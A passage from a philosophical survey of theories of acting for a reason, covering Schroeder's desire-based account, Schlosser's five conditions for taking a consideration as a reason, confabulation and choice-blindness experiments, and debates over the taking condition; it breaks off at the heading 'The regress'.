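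On Schroeder's account, as McPherson describes it in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, desires make certain considerations strike people as reasons, and people then come to believe that they are reasons, much as someone who seems to see a tree comes to believe that a tree is there. When the belief is true, this is no accident, because the desire that makes the dancing strike Ronnie as a reason also helps to make it one.

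McPherson objects that the comparison works only for a person's own reasons. Her aunt's loneliness may strike Ana as a reason for her cousin to visit just as directly as it strikes her as a reason to visit. But her desires direct her attention to what would promote her own ends, not her cousin's. Schroeder would have to explain the two thoughts differently, although they seem to be of the same kind. The objection does less harm to his account of acting for a reason, since Ana can act only on her own reasons. But it suggests that thinking of something as a reason involves more than having one's attention drawn to it by a desire.

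Schroeder's definition avoids some objections to Scanlon's account of desire. Someone can want to go home without insistent thoughts about home, because the considerations need to come to mind only when the person thinks about a relevant action. A cat can also have desires under this definition without any idea of a reason, if it has beliefs about what its actions will bring about.

Quinn's radio man is harder to classify. If he turns on radios but the fact that they are off never catches his attention, he has no desire in Schroeder's sense. But suppose that whenever he considers crossing a room, he finds himself thinking that the radio there is off, and this prompts him to turn it on. In that case, he desires that radios be on, and Schroeder's theory implies that he has a normative reason to turn them on.

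Schroeder accepts such consequences. In a review of *Slaves of the Passions*, David Sobel points out that on Schroeder's view people even have a reason to eat their cars, which contain some useful nutrients. Schroeder replies that such reasons have very little weight. Saying that someone has a reason normally suggests that the reason is worth considering, so the claim sounds false when the reason is tiny, even if it is true. Sobel finds this explanation compelling if the reasons really are tiny. It is less convincing for the radio man, whose case was meant to show that nothing at all counts in favor of what he does.

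### Desires as background conditions

Suppose Katie needs help and Ryan is wondering whether to help her. Schroeder considers an argument, suggested to him by Thomas Nagel's work, that a Humean must describe Ryan as thinking in an unattractive way. People who deliberate well think about their reasons. So if Ryan's desires are his reasons, or parts of them, he must think about his desires to deliberate well. But thinking about his own desires would be self-absorbed when the question is whether to help someone else.

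Schroeder rejects the assumption that Ryan's desires are parts of his reasons. He distinguishes a reason from its background conditions, the further facts that explain why it is a reason. Ryan's reason is that Katie needs help, and his desire that she be all right is a background condition. Ryan can therefore take account of all his reasons by thinking about Katie.

Pettit and Smith had also put desires in the background, but they counted them as part of the agent's motivating reason. For Schroeder, Ryan is thinking of his whole reason when he thinks about Katie's need.

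Sobel doubts that this makes Ryan less self-absorbed. Someone who reminds himself that he likes coffee every morning before buying some is wasting time, but he is not deliberating badly. Sobel also thinks that self-absorption depends on what people want, not on how conscious they are of wanting it. If Ryan's desires all concerned his own comfort, he would be self-absorbed even if he never thought about them. This seems right, but it does little to undermine Schroeder's account of Ryan's reason, because Ryan desires something for Katie and thinks about her.

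Gregory argues for the charge of self-absorption differently. Even if Ryan need not think about background conditions, he may surely think about anything that affects what reasons he has. Suppose he asks whether Katie's need is a reason for him to help. On Schroeder's theory, the answer depends on his desires, so he may consult them and give them a special status that he gives to nobody else's. Gregory considers this objectionably self-regarding.

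A Humean can reply that a theory of what makes something a reason is not advice on how to deliberate. This does not obviously answer Gregory's point that the theory would still permit Ryan to deliberate in this way. But the objection is to Schroeder's theory of normative reasons. Someone could hold that Katie's need is a reason for everyone, whatever they want, and still accept that Ryan takes it as a reason because of a desire.

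Bedke raises a problem about Ronnie's reason to dance once he is at the party. The fact that there is dancing at the party explains why Ronnie should leave the house and find the dance floor. But once he is there, Schroeder needs a fact that explains why dancing would promote Ronnie's dancing, and the only candidate seems to be that by dancing he makes it the case that he dances. Nobody would give this as a reason, and it would be very odd to think about it while deliberating, arguably odder than thinking about one's own desires.

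Bedke's problem also affects Schroeder's account of taking something as a reason. Schlosser argues that a reason to use a means depends on a reason to pursue the end, so a theory has to explain how people can take something as a reason to pursue an end that serves no further end. Schroeder can explain why Cassidy treats her promise as a reason to go to dinner. If she wants to keep her promises, the fact that she promised obviously helps to explain why going would keep one of them. But this doesn't identify anything she takes as a reason to keep her promises.

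Perhaps Schroeder should answer that people need not take anything as a reason for their final ends. Ronnie dances on purpose, and if someone asks why, he may say that he just likes it. Anscombe allowed that people can act intentionally for no particular reason. This answer is plausible for dancing but not for promises, since many people think they have a reason to keep a promise besides wanting to keep it.

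### George's racist thoughts

Schlosser argues that salience is not enough for taking something as a reason. In his example, George sometimes finds himself thinking about racist ends, and actions that would promote them, when he is deciding what to do. He always dismisses these thoughts because they conflict with his values. The considerations are salient in Schroeder's sense, since George finds himself thinking about them, but he does not seem to take them as reasons.

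Schroeder can first reply that his definition requires the considerations to tend to prompt George to act, as well as to be salient to him. If they come into his head like an annoying song and do not incline him to act, then he has no racist desire and does not take any racist consideration as a reason. Schlosser mentions George's thoughts but does not say whether they incline him to act.

Suppose instead that George is looking for a seat on the train, and a racist thought about one of the passengers inclines him to walk on to the next carriage. He rejects the thought and sits down. Schroeder can now compare George's experience to seeing an optical illusion. The thought strikes George as a reason to move on, but he doesn't believe that it is one.

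The comparison describes George well, but it raises a problem. If George can be struck by the thought and still not take it as a reason, taking must involve more than salience and prompting. The obvious addition is that George accepts the appearance, and this acceptance looks like Scanlon's judgment.

To avoid this, Schroeder could use George's other desires to explain why he dismisses the racist thought. George wants to treat people fairly, so other considerations are salient to him too, such as how the passenger would feel if he walked past. This desire would explain why he sits down. But the racist thought would then seem to be a reason that other reasons outweigh, while George thinks it is not a reason at all.

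Schroeder can reply to this with his account of weight. He holds that a reason's weight depends on the reasons for and against giving it weight, and is not proportional to the strength of the desire that explains it. George's desire to be fair could draw his attention to considerations against giving the racist thought any weight, however insistent the thought is. This is probably Schroeder's best reply, and it explains how George dismisses the thought without adding a judgment of Scanlon's kind. But it commits Schroeder to saying that George has a racist desire, and therefore at least a tiny normative reason to act on it.

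The dispute matters more in practice if George gives in. One day he is tired, the thought comes, and he walks on to the next carriage without noticing why. On Schroeder's account, he moved for a racist reason if his having this reason explains why he moved. On Schlosser's account, the thought may have influenced George without being his reason. Many people would side with Schroeder and think George's sincere values do not change why he moved. But they would probably also think he differs from someone who moves without objecting to the thought, and salience alone does not capture this difference.

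### Acting out of habit

Schlosser's examples of habit suggest that salience is not necessary either. Pete locks his front door whenever he goes out. He is thinking about something else, not about burglars, but he still seems to lock the door for a reason.

Schroeder defines desire in terms of a disposition, and people can have a disposition that nothing is currently triggering. Pete is disposed to think about burglars when he considers whether to lock the door, but this morning he doesn't consider it. If his daughter called out that he needn't bother, burglars would come to mind at once. He therefore has the desire and a subjective reason to lock the door.

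This shows that Pete has a reason, but not that he acted for it. According to the definition of desire, considerations prompt people to act by being salient, and nothing was salient to Pete. Schroeder can appeal instead to his account of acting for a reason, which requires only that Pete's having the reason explain what he did. Perhaps having the reason explains why Pete still has the habit. If he moved to an island without burglars and soon stopped locking his door, this would suggest that his concern about burglars had sustained the habit. If he kept locking it for twenty years, it would be more natural to say that he does it from habit alone.

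Schlosser would not accept that a desire has to be involved. A child may start locking the door because a parent says so, and keep the habit without ever acquiring a relevant desire. In another of his examples, Joe goes to the fridge for a Martini after work. He may want one, or he may be acting from habit with no desire for a drink. Schlosser adds that Joe could order a Martini at an office celebration because it will be pleasant, without wanting a Martini or any other drink.

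Here the two philosophers may be using "desire" differently. Joe can have no craving for a drink and still be disposed to think of the pleasure and order a Martini because of it. That disposition is enough for a desire in Schroeder's sense. Schlosser suspects that such replies succeed only by defining "desire" to include something most people would not call a desire.

The suspicion is fair if "desire" is only a new name for reason-taking. But Schroeder claims that a single state directs people's attention, prompts them to act and explains why Ronnie has a reason that Bradley lacks. This is a substantive claim, whatever we call the state. It would be false if, for instance, what held Joe's attention regularly differed from what moved him to act.

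### Ana and the inheritance

Suppose Ana wants her aunt to have some comfort. When she thinks about catching the bus, she finds herself thinking that a visit will cheer her aunt up, and this prompts her to go. Schroeder and Scanlon agree that she acts on this consideration. Scanlon thinks she needs only to judge that it counts in favour of going, but Schroeder thinks she could not take it as a reason in this way without a desire. If Ana lost all concern for her aunt but still judged that the comfort counted in favour of a visit, Scanlon would expect her to go if she were rational. Schroeder would expect her to go only if she had some other desire, perhaps a desire to do what she has reason to do.

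In the version where Ana thinks it shabby to visit for money, the inheritance may keep coming to mind and prompting her to go. Schroeder can say that she goes for the money, despite what she sincerely tells people. Scanlon can say the same, but he would count her as less than fully rational, since the money still seems to her like a reason after she has judged that it isn't one. Schroeder's definition doesn't imply that she is less than fully rational, since a desire can keep directing attention whatever a person believes.

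Ana might instead never think about the money directly, but listen closely whenever her aunt mentions the will. Scanlon and his opponents could not settle whether this habit shows that she takes the money as a reason or only that she wants it. Schroeder does not have to choose, because on his account wanting the money includes being disposed to notice remarks like her aunt's and to act on them.

But suppose the money moved Ana without ever affecting what she noticed or thought about, even in circumstances that would normally bring it to mind. The state that moved her would then not be a desire in Schroeder's sense, and he would have to deny that she went for the money. Michael Smith could still say that she did, because he requires only a state that disposes her to pursue the money and a belief about how to get it.

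## Schlosser's account: being disposed to give the reason, 2012

In 2012 Markus Schlosser proposed that taking something as a reason depends partly on what a person would say. If Ana takes her aunt's comfort as a reason to visit, she is disposed to mention it when someone asks her to justify going, and this disposition helps to cause her visit. Scanlon had explained reason-taking as a kind of judgment, and Schroeder by the way desire directs attention. Both were defending theories of normative reasons, whereas Schlosser wanted an account of action that did not depend on any view in ethics. He offered it as a plausible alternative to the desire-belief model and did not claim to refute that model.

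### Four ways to explain a visit

Schlosser distinguishes four kinds of explanation, each more demanding than the one before:

- A psychological explanation cites any mental states, conscious or unconscious, that explain the action. A half-remembered film set in a hospital may have put the visit into Ana's head.
- A psychological reason explanation cites mental states that also make the action rational. Ana's wish for the money and her belief that a visit may secure it would do this, even if she sees no reason to go for the money.
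- An explanation by the agent's reasons says that Ana went because she took something as a reason. She may have been wrong, as she was when she thought that nobody else was coming on Tuesday.
- An explanation by good reasons adds that what she took as a reason really was one.

Defenders of the desire-belief model will say that the third kind of explanation is only a version of the second. Schlosser repeats that people can act on a desire without seeing any reason to, and adds that they need not be opposed to the desire. Frankfurt's willing addict may be content with his craving, know that he has no good reason to take the drug, and take it simply because he wants to.

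The four kinds also help answer the objection that the account is too demanding. Three-year-olds and many animals seem to act for reasons, though they cannot justify anything. Schlosser accepts that their desires and beliefs can make their actions rational, and that they can choose means that are in fact good. He thinks adults can also regard their means and ends as justified. He doesn't mind which of these abilities we call "acting for reasons", as long as we accept that they differ. His dispute with the desire-belief model is therefore partly verbal, but there is still a substantive question of whether desires and beliefs can explain the ability to regard means and ends as justified.

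### Contents and dispositions

Schlosser divides theories of reason-taking into content accounts and dispositional accounts. On a content account, Ana takes her aunt's comfort as a reason if she has a belief, or something like one, with the content that the comfort is a reason to visit. On a dispositional account, she needs only to be disposed to think and behave in certain ways, and these dispositions do not constitute an attitude about reasons. Scanlon gives a content account, and Schroeder gives a dispositional one.

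Schlosser thinks dispositional accounts based on desire are too weak, as the case of George's racist thoughts was meant to show. But he thinks many content accounts are too strong, since Ana need not be thinking of the comfort as a reason, or ever have considered whether it is one.

A weaker content account would require only that Ana be disposed to agree that the comfort is a reason. Schlosser argues that this requirement is too weak. Suppose George picked up racist opinions as a child and is still disposed to agree with them, although he rejects them whenever he reflects. He may never act in the light of those opinions.

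Schlosser's solution comes from Anscombe's question "Why?". He asks how George would justify an action if someone asked him to. If George would cite a racist opinion to justify moving to the next carriage, it is hard to deny that he takes it as a reason to move. If he would only nod when someone else voiced the opinion, he need not take it as a reason for anything. Schlosser calls this a version of the content account, but says we could equally call it a hybrid. Someone disposed to cite a reason in this way has an attitude about reasons, but may have acquired it by upbringing or imitation, without ever considering whether the reason is a good one.

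### The five conditions

A disposition to give a reason is not enough, since people can learn which reasons others accept and repeat them without ever using them to decide what to do. Schlosser therefore holds that someone takes a consideration R as a reason for an action A, in practical reasoning, if and only if:

1. the person takes R to be the case;
2. taking R to be the case disposes the person to do A;
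3. the person is aware of being disposed in this way;
4. the person is disposed to give R as a reason for A in normative discussion; and
5. the disposition to give R causes, in the right way, the effect described in condition 2.

Suppose Ana is wondering on Tuesday evening whether to visit her aunt. It seems to her that a visit would comfort her aunt, which is enough to meet condition 1, even if her aunt would rather sleep. The thought moves her towards going, so she meets condition 2. She would still meet it if she then remembered her cold and decided to stay away from the ward, because the thought would have moved her towards going even though she had stronger reason not to.

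For the awareness in condition 3, it is enough that thinking about her aunt's comfort turns Ana's attention to the visit, or calls up an image of it, and that she is aware of this. She need not be aware that the comfort justifies the visit. Schlosser says that this awareness may be mistaken, because a consideration can seem to move someone when it does not. His wording of the condition is therefore slightly misleading, since nobody can be aware of an influence that does not exist. In such a case, Ana would only have the impression of being moved.

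Schlosser takes the term "normative discussion" from Allan Gibbard and uses it for any situation in which people explain, justify or discuss their actions by giving justifying reasons, including in their own heads. Ana can meet condition 4 and still keep quiet. If she did take the money as a reason, she might be too embarrassed to tell the nurse, or realise as she began to answer that it was a poor reason. Schlosser requires only that she have the disposition for the time being.

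Condition 5 excludes coincidences. Suppose the thought of comforting her aunt moves Ana only because the word "comfort" reminds her of the armchairs in the hospital café. She also happens to be disposed to cite her aunt's comfort as her reason, because nieces are supposed to care about that. She could then meet the first four conditions, but what she is disposed to say would be unrelated to why the thought moves her.

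To explain how someone acts for a reason, Schlosser adds an intention. A person does A for the reason R if and only if:

1. the person takes R as a reason for A, either in practical reasoning or simply by being disposed to give R as a reason in normative discussion;
2. the person intends to do A;
3. the person does A;
4. taking R as a reason causes or sustains this intention in the right way; and
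5. the intention causes and guides the action in the right way.

Ana decides to visit because comforting her aunt seems to her a good reason to go. Her intention gets her to the bus stop and leads her to find another route when the bus does not come. Even if she is also disposed to mention the money, her reason is the consideration that produced her intention, so Schlosser has an answer to Davidson's Challenge. For deviant causal chains, he proposes that each link must be an exercise of a disposition that rationalises what follows. The climber's case fails this condition because the climber's grip was loosened by fear, which is not a disposition of this kind.

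Six months later, Ana visits her aunt every Tuesday without thinking about it. Her aunt's comfort does not cross her mind, so she is not taking it as a reason in practical reasoning. But if anyone asked, she would say that the visits cheer her aunt up. According to Schlosser, she goes for this reason if her disposition to give it helps to explain why she goes. She need not have started going for that reason, just as the child who first locked the door on a parent's orders may later lock it for a reason.

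A disposition to say something does not obviously explain a bus journey. Ana's concern for her aunt seems to explain both her answer and her journey, in which case neither explains the other. Schlosser suggests that the disposition could be what Fred Dretske calls a structuring cause, which explains why one event leads to another. For example, the wiring in a house explains why pressing a switch turns on a lamp. This answer is coherent, but a defender of desires will say that the structuring cause in Ana's case is her desire for her aunt to have some comfort, and that her disposition to talk about it is a side effect. Schlosser must also claim that people often have such a structuring cause without a desire.

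### Causes without desires

Schlosser keeps Davidson's causal requirement because he thinks it explains how reasons motivate people. Ana goes for her aunt's sake only if taking the comfort as a reason motivates her and explains why she goes, and he thinks it can do this only if it plays a causal role. He leaves desire out of his account because he finds that desires play different roles in different cases.

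For example, Alinka wants to be a famous writer, so she studies literature and goes to evening classes. She would not see reasons to do these things without that desire, but she probably also would not see them if she did not value good writing. An urge for a Martini may trigger Joe's standing disposition to treat the pleasure of drinking one as a reason. But Joe may first have tried a Martini because somebody suggested it, and acquired the disposition by finding that he liked it. Schlosser cites research by the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, who argue that the brain systems for wanting and liking can operate independently.

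Michael Smith provides the main argument against Schlosser's account. Smith argues that having a motivating reason involves having a goal, and that having a goal is a kind of desiring. Schlosser answers by dividing motivation into two stages. Ana first takes her aunt's comfort as a reason to visit. Since this could explain a later visit, it counts as a motivating reason on Smith's own definition. But Ana has not yet decided to visit, and she may acquire that goal only at the next stage, when she forms the intention. Schlosser concludes that someone can have a motivating reason before having the goal, so Smith's first premise is false.

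Schlosser allows that anyone who acts intentionally wants to do what they do, in a broad sense of "want". But he denies that this shows that a single type of mental state, desire, lies behind every action.

Smith has a good reply to the claim that Ana has no goal at the first stage. According to condition 2, the thought of her aunt's comfort already disposes her to go. Smith explains desires by what they dispose people to do, and people can desire things they have not decided to pursue. If such a desire is enough for a goal, Ana has a goal before she forms an intention. Schlosser could answer that being moved by a thought differs from being disposed to change the world until it fits some end. If Ana heard, before making up her mind, that the buses had stopped, she might not look for another way to go. But people with weak desires also give up easily, so her giving up would not clearly distinguish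 her state from a desire.

The second stage also raises a problem, because Smith's third premise counts any state that the world must fit as a desire, and this includes intentions. So even if Ana forms her intention without any earlier desire, Smith can say that she has a desire when she acts. Schlosser has to reject that premise as well, and his remarks about the broad sense of "want" suggest that he would.

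Schlosser's answer therefore succeeds only in part. It shows that Smith's argument does not establish that every intention must come from an earlier desire, unless "goal" already covers whatever moves Ana before she decides. But it leaves open whether people can act without any desire in Smith's wide sense. Nagel had already described a position between the two, in which seeing a reason produces the desire.

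### When people give the wrong reason

Schlosser's account depends partly on the reasons people are disposed to give, so it matters how often those reasons are the ones that moved them. The best-known evidence that people get their reasons wrong comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In what they presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 people which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked directly. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found a marked preference for items further to the right.

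In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Learning the pair "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited them when explaining their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". People also reported influences that the researchers could not find. In one experiment, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a baby drowns. Including a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

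Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly have caused them, not by observing what did. On this view, even people who give the right explanation usually reach it this way, and they are right because the true cause happens to be plausible. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

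Suppose a shopper says she chose the right-hand stockings for their quality. She takes them to be better and is disposed to give their quality as her reason, so she meets Schlosser's conditions 1 and 4. If the thought of quality did not move her, condition 2 fails. Condition 5 then fails too, because there is no influence for her disposition to cause, and the awareness in condition 3 is an illusion. The position of the stockings explains her choice, but it was not her reason either, because she would never offer it as a justification. Unless something else she would cite moved her, she did not act for a reason in Schlosser's sense.

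But perhaps she did choose the pair for its quality. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop an objection that Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made in 1978. Shoppers usually look at the items one by one, from left to right. Suppose they prefer each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the last. If the stockings are identical, this rule leads them to the pair on the far right. Position affects the order in which they compare the pairs, but they choose by judging quality. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice.

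If this is right, the shopper can meet all five conditions, since she is right about her reason even though she is wrong about the stockings. The experiment cannot settle this, because the interviewers did not ask people whether they had compared the pairs in this way. The objection applies less well to the detergent study, but naming the first detergent that comes to mind is hardly a clear case of acting for a reason.

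*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends the shoppers differently, arguing that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This argument may successfully defend introspection, but it gives less support to the claim that people know their reasons, because Schlosser's conditions are partly about causes. A shopper could observe herself deciding and still be wrong about what caused her choice. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence for unconscious influences, but think that Newell and Shanks understate that evidence.

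### Choice blindness

The stocking study found a pattern across a group, so it could not show which shoppers were mistaken. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who were mistaken. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had not chosen, and asked why they had chosen it.

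The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick, which left 354 usable switches. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at once, and no more than 26% when detections that came out in later interviews were included. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have noticed such a switch. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews ruled out the possibility that some had noticed but were too polite to say so.

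Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of switched choices and real ones. Some explanations mentioned features only the substituted face had, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman says he chose her for her dark hair. Others fitted the original choice, as when someone looking at a solemn face says he chose her because she smiled.

The man who mentions dark hair fails condition 1. When he pointed, he did not think the woman he was choosing had dark hair, so that consideration could not have moved him towards choosing her, and he fails conditions 2 and 5 as well. He meets condition 4 only after he sees the wrong photograph, which is too late to have caused his choice. The reply about distal causes does not help him. Vaguer answers, such as "she has a nice face", are harder to assess because they could be true of both women.

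Later studies found similar effects. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) analysed reports from 80 new participants, who detected 27.5% of the switches. They counted words and compared meanings by computer, and found very few differences between 163 explanations of switched choices and 228 explanations of real ones. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly swapped jams and teas that people had just chosen. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. These studies come from the same research group, but McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) applied the method to investments and pensions in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*.

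Johansson and colleagues raise the radical possibility that people normally invent their explanations, since the invented ones look just like the others. But similar reports can have different origins. Someone holding the photograph he really chose can look at it and describe what attracted him. This method misleads him only if somebody has switched the photographs, just as reading a clock misleads people only if the clock is wrong.

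There is also evidence that people know something about what moves them. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which family doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 charts showing how much weight different doctors had given to factors such as age and cholesterol, and picked the three that looked most like their own pattern. Their picks included their own chart only about half the time (48%), but this was well above the 25% expected by chance.

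Unlike Anscombe's account, Schlosser's allows for sincere mistakes, because a person can meet condition 4 without meeting the causal conditions. But it would face a serious problem if people usually became disposed to give a reason only when asked for it. The disposition would then come too late to cause their actions, and hardly anything people do would count as done for a reason. The experiments do not show that the disposition usually comes this late. Before the card trick, a participant would presumably have said that he was pointing to a face because he found it more attractive, and this would have been true. He makes a mistake only afterwards, when he tries to say what made it attractive.

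## Whether acting for a reason requires seeing it as a reason

Scanlon, Schroeder and Schlosser agree that Ana visits for the sake of her aunt's comfort only if she takes that comfort as a reason, but they disagree about what this involves. Many philosophers now defend a more specific claim, the taking condition, that a consideration is the reason for which someone acts only if that person represents it as a normative reason. To meet this condition, Ana must in some way think of her aunt's comfort as counting in favour of the visit. Scanlon's judgments meet it, but Schlosser's dispositions to give a reason may not. Since the early 2000s, critics have argued that people can act for reasons without meeting the condition.

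### Singh's three constraints

Singh (2019), in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, defends the condition by asking what sort of thing a motivating reason could be. He states three constraints:

1. Motivating reasons must be the kind of thing that can be a normative reason.
2. They must also be able to fail to be normative reasons, either because they do not count in favour of the action or because they are not facts.
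3. They must depend only on the internal facts about the agent's mental states, so that they cannot change unless something changes inside the agent's mind.

The first two constraints allow for both good and bad reasons. Koah meets a mountain lion on a hike, knows that mountain lions are dangerous, and decides to fight it for that reason, though the danger does not favour fighting. Alice takes allergy medicine because she mistakenly thinks she is having an allergic reaction, which would favour taking the medicine if it were happening.

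The third constraint concerns what the agent believes, not what the agent knows, since knowledge depends partly on the outside world. Rodrigo has read that his aunt's plane lands at five, so he believes she will be ready for him to pick up at half past five. A few seconds later the airline delays the flight by an hour, but he has stopped checking and doesn't find out. Singh thinks it would be odd to say that Rodrigo's reason for his belief has changed.

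Singh argues that each of the main rival views breaks one of these rules. Davidson and Smith identify motivating reasons with mental states, but normative reasons are usually facts about the world, such as the danger a lion poses. Alvarez identifies motivating reasons with facts, which implies that Alice takes her medicine for no reason. Alvarez replies that this is often natural to say. If a man stabs someone because he dislikes the victim's shoes, we would say he had no reason to. Singh answers that the man had no normative reason, but that the shoes were still his motivating reason. A third group holds that the reason is a fact when the agent is right and a belief (or a fact about a belief) when the agent is wrong. On this view, Rodrigo's reason would change when the airline delayed the flight, even though nothing in his mind had changed.

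Singh concludes that motivating reasons are propositions, which can be true or false, and that facts are true propositions. A proposition is the reason for which someone acts if and only if:

- (a) the person represents it as a normative reason for the action; and
- (b) this representation explains the action in the right way.

Condition (b) is Singh's answer to Davidson's Challenge. If Ana represents both the comfort and the inheritance as reasons to go, she acts for the one whose representation explains her visit. According to Singh, a representation explains an action in the right way if it makes the action intelligible by showing what the agent saw in its favor. Singh does not say whether such explanations are causal, so he leaves the problem of deviant causal chains unresolved.

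The three constraints support the claim that reasons are propositions better than they support condition (a). Davidson could still treat desires and beliefs as causes and say that Ana's reason is what she believes, that a visit will comfort her aunt. That reason can be a fact, can be false, and changes only when she changes her mind. So the case for (a) depends mostly on Singh's claim about intelligibility. He thinks that if Ana saw nothing in favour of going, nobody could assess her visit as rational or irrational, because something inside her would merely have pushed her to the hospital.

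Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* (2017), sets out a more direct argument, though he rejects its conclusion. The first premise is that a person who acts for a reason must respond to its justifying force, not just to the consideration itself. Suppose a man with an extreme fear of fire hears an alarm and bolts for the exit. The alarm is a reason to leave, and he leaves because of it, but in his panic he does not register that it counts in favour of leaving, so he does not act for that reason. The second premise is that a person can respond to a consideration's justifying force only by representing the consideration as a reason. The taking condition follows from these premises, so its critics have to reject at least one.

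### Children and animals

A two-year-old drags a chair to the kitchen counter because the biscuits are up there. She seems to be acting for a reason, though she may not have the concept of a normative reason.

Singh replies that representing something as a reason requires very little. The child only has to represent the biscuits and moving the chair under some concept of one thing supporting another. She need not have a word for the relation of counting in favour, believe that the biscuits stand in this relation to moving the chair, or conclude that moving the chair is the best thing to do. Someone might object that small children and some animals lack even this concept. Singh answers that if they really act for reasons, "then of course they have this concept".

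This answer assumes that the taking condition is true, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts the condition because of children. Singh needs evidence that the child has the concept, other than the fact that the child acts for reasons. It would not be enough that she stops dragging the chair when she sees that the biscuit tin is empty, because a desire for biscuits and a belief about where they are would explain that too.

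Butterfill, by contrast, denies in *Two kinds of purposive action* that infants and animals act as reflective adults do. Infants, dogs and rats fit their actions to their purposes and respond to reasons, "but never knowingly". Adults often act in the same way. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without knowing whether they are trying to reach the door in time or make the driver notice and wait. In other cases, people are aware of their reasons as reasons, and this awareness helps cause their actions.

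If the agent need not be aware of the reason, something else has to determine what the reason is. Butterfill describes a family of theories, including Ruth Millikan's, on which the action's function determines the reason. Suppose a rat presses a lever to get food, and does so because pressing levers has succeeded in the past by releasing food. On these theories, the rat's reason is that pressing the lever releases food, regardless of what the rat thinks about levers. Butterfill argues that such theories describe unreflective action, while theories that appeal to the agent's state of mind describe action on reasons the agent is aware of.

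Müller (2023), who defends the taking condition, doubts that there are two senses of acting for a reason. "She moved the chair because the biscuits were on the counter" seems to mean the same thing whether the speaker means a toddler or an adult. This counts against the view that children act for reasons only in a weaker sense. It is less of a problem for Butterfill, who can say that in both cases the sentence gives the reason without specifying how that reason produced the action.

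### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him is stealing. He decides to turn Jim in and paddles off to do it. But when two armed men ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he did wrong out of weakness.

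The philosopher Nomy Arpaly denies that Huck's act was a lucky lapse. In her reading, he cannot hand Jim over because their days of talking have led him to respond to Jim as a person like himself, although he never thinks of it in those terms. He therefore acts for the reason that makes his act right, and deserves credit for it. Arpaly calls this kind of case inverse akrasia, since Huck does the right thing against his own mistaken judgment about what he ought to do.

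Huck is a clear counterexample to the view that people act for reasons only when they do what they judge best. Singh's weaker condition requires only that Huck represent something as counting in favour of the lie, even if he thinks other things count more heavily against it. The novel fits this condition fairly well, because Jim has just called Huck his only friend, and this visibly weighs with Huck as he paddles away.

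The case is harder for Singh if Huck sincerely believes that friendship with a runaway slave is no reason to protect him. Singh would then have to say that Huck represents the friendship as a reason at some level, against his own belief. Müller suggests that people have implicit cognition of reasons, which can conflict with their explicit beliefs, and this could be true of Huck. But Arpaly's supporters can say that Huck's warmth towards Jim and his inability to betray him already explain what he does, and that nothing in the story requires a further, hidden thought about reasons.

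### Explaining without justifying

Kieran Setiya rejects the first premise of the argument that Silverstein sets out. He thinks that people who act for a reason must have a view about what explains their action, but not about what justifies it. In his example, a man runs out of a burning house in his underwear and leaves his family inside. A neighbour tells him that the fire is a reason to go upstairs and rescue them. The man agrees, and says that the danger is the reason for which he is running, but that it is not a reason for him to run away.

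Setiya takes this from Anscombe's question "Why?". When someone asks the man why he is outside, he can cite the danger as an explanation without adding that it was a good reason, or any reason, to leave.

The example isn't ideal, because the danger surely counts somewhat in favour of leaving a burning house, and the man may only mean that his family's danger counts for much more. Singh discusses a closer case, in which Luke goes downstairs for the umpteenth time to check that he has locked the front door, while telling himself that the tiny chance he forgot is no reason to go. According to Singh, either Luke still represents this chance as a reason at some level, or a compulsion is driving him and he is not acting for a reason.

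A critic can complain that Singh would sort any counterexample in this way. Singh would place Luke in one group or the other, but he does not say what would show which group is right. Still, the choice is not arbitrary. If Luke says he can't stop himself, most people would agree that a compulsion is moving him. If he goes down calmly, saying "just to be safe", they would probably conclude that he sees some reason to go.

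Silverstein has a different objection to Setiya. If a neighbour criticises the man for acting for a bad reason, part of the criticism is that the reason was bad. It makes no sense to direct this criticism at someone who cannot respond to the goodness or badness of reasons. On Setiya's view, the ability to act for reasons is distinct from the ability to respond to justifications. But Silverstein observes that every creature we know to be able to act for reasons can also respond to justifications, and he finds it hard to imagine one that can't. Setiya can explain why responding to justifications requires the ability to act for reasons, since people who had no idea why they were acting could not stop themselves from acting for bad reasons. But this does not explain why anyone who can act for reasons can also respond to justifications.

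This is a fair challenge, though "every creature we know" means little more than human beings past early childhood. If both abilities develop as children learn to talk about what they are doing, they could regularly occur together and still be separate abilities. Setiya's view also does not help with small children, since a toddler who has no concept of a justification is unlikely to have a view about what explains her own behaviour.

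### The regress

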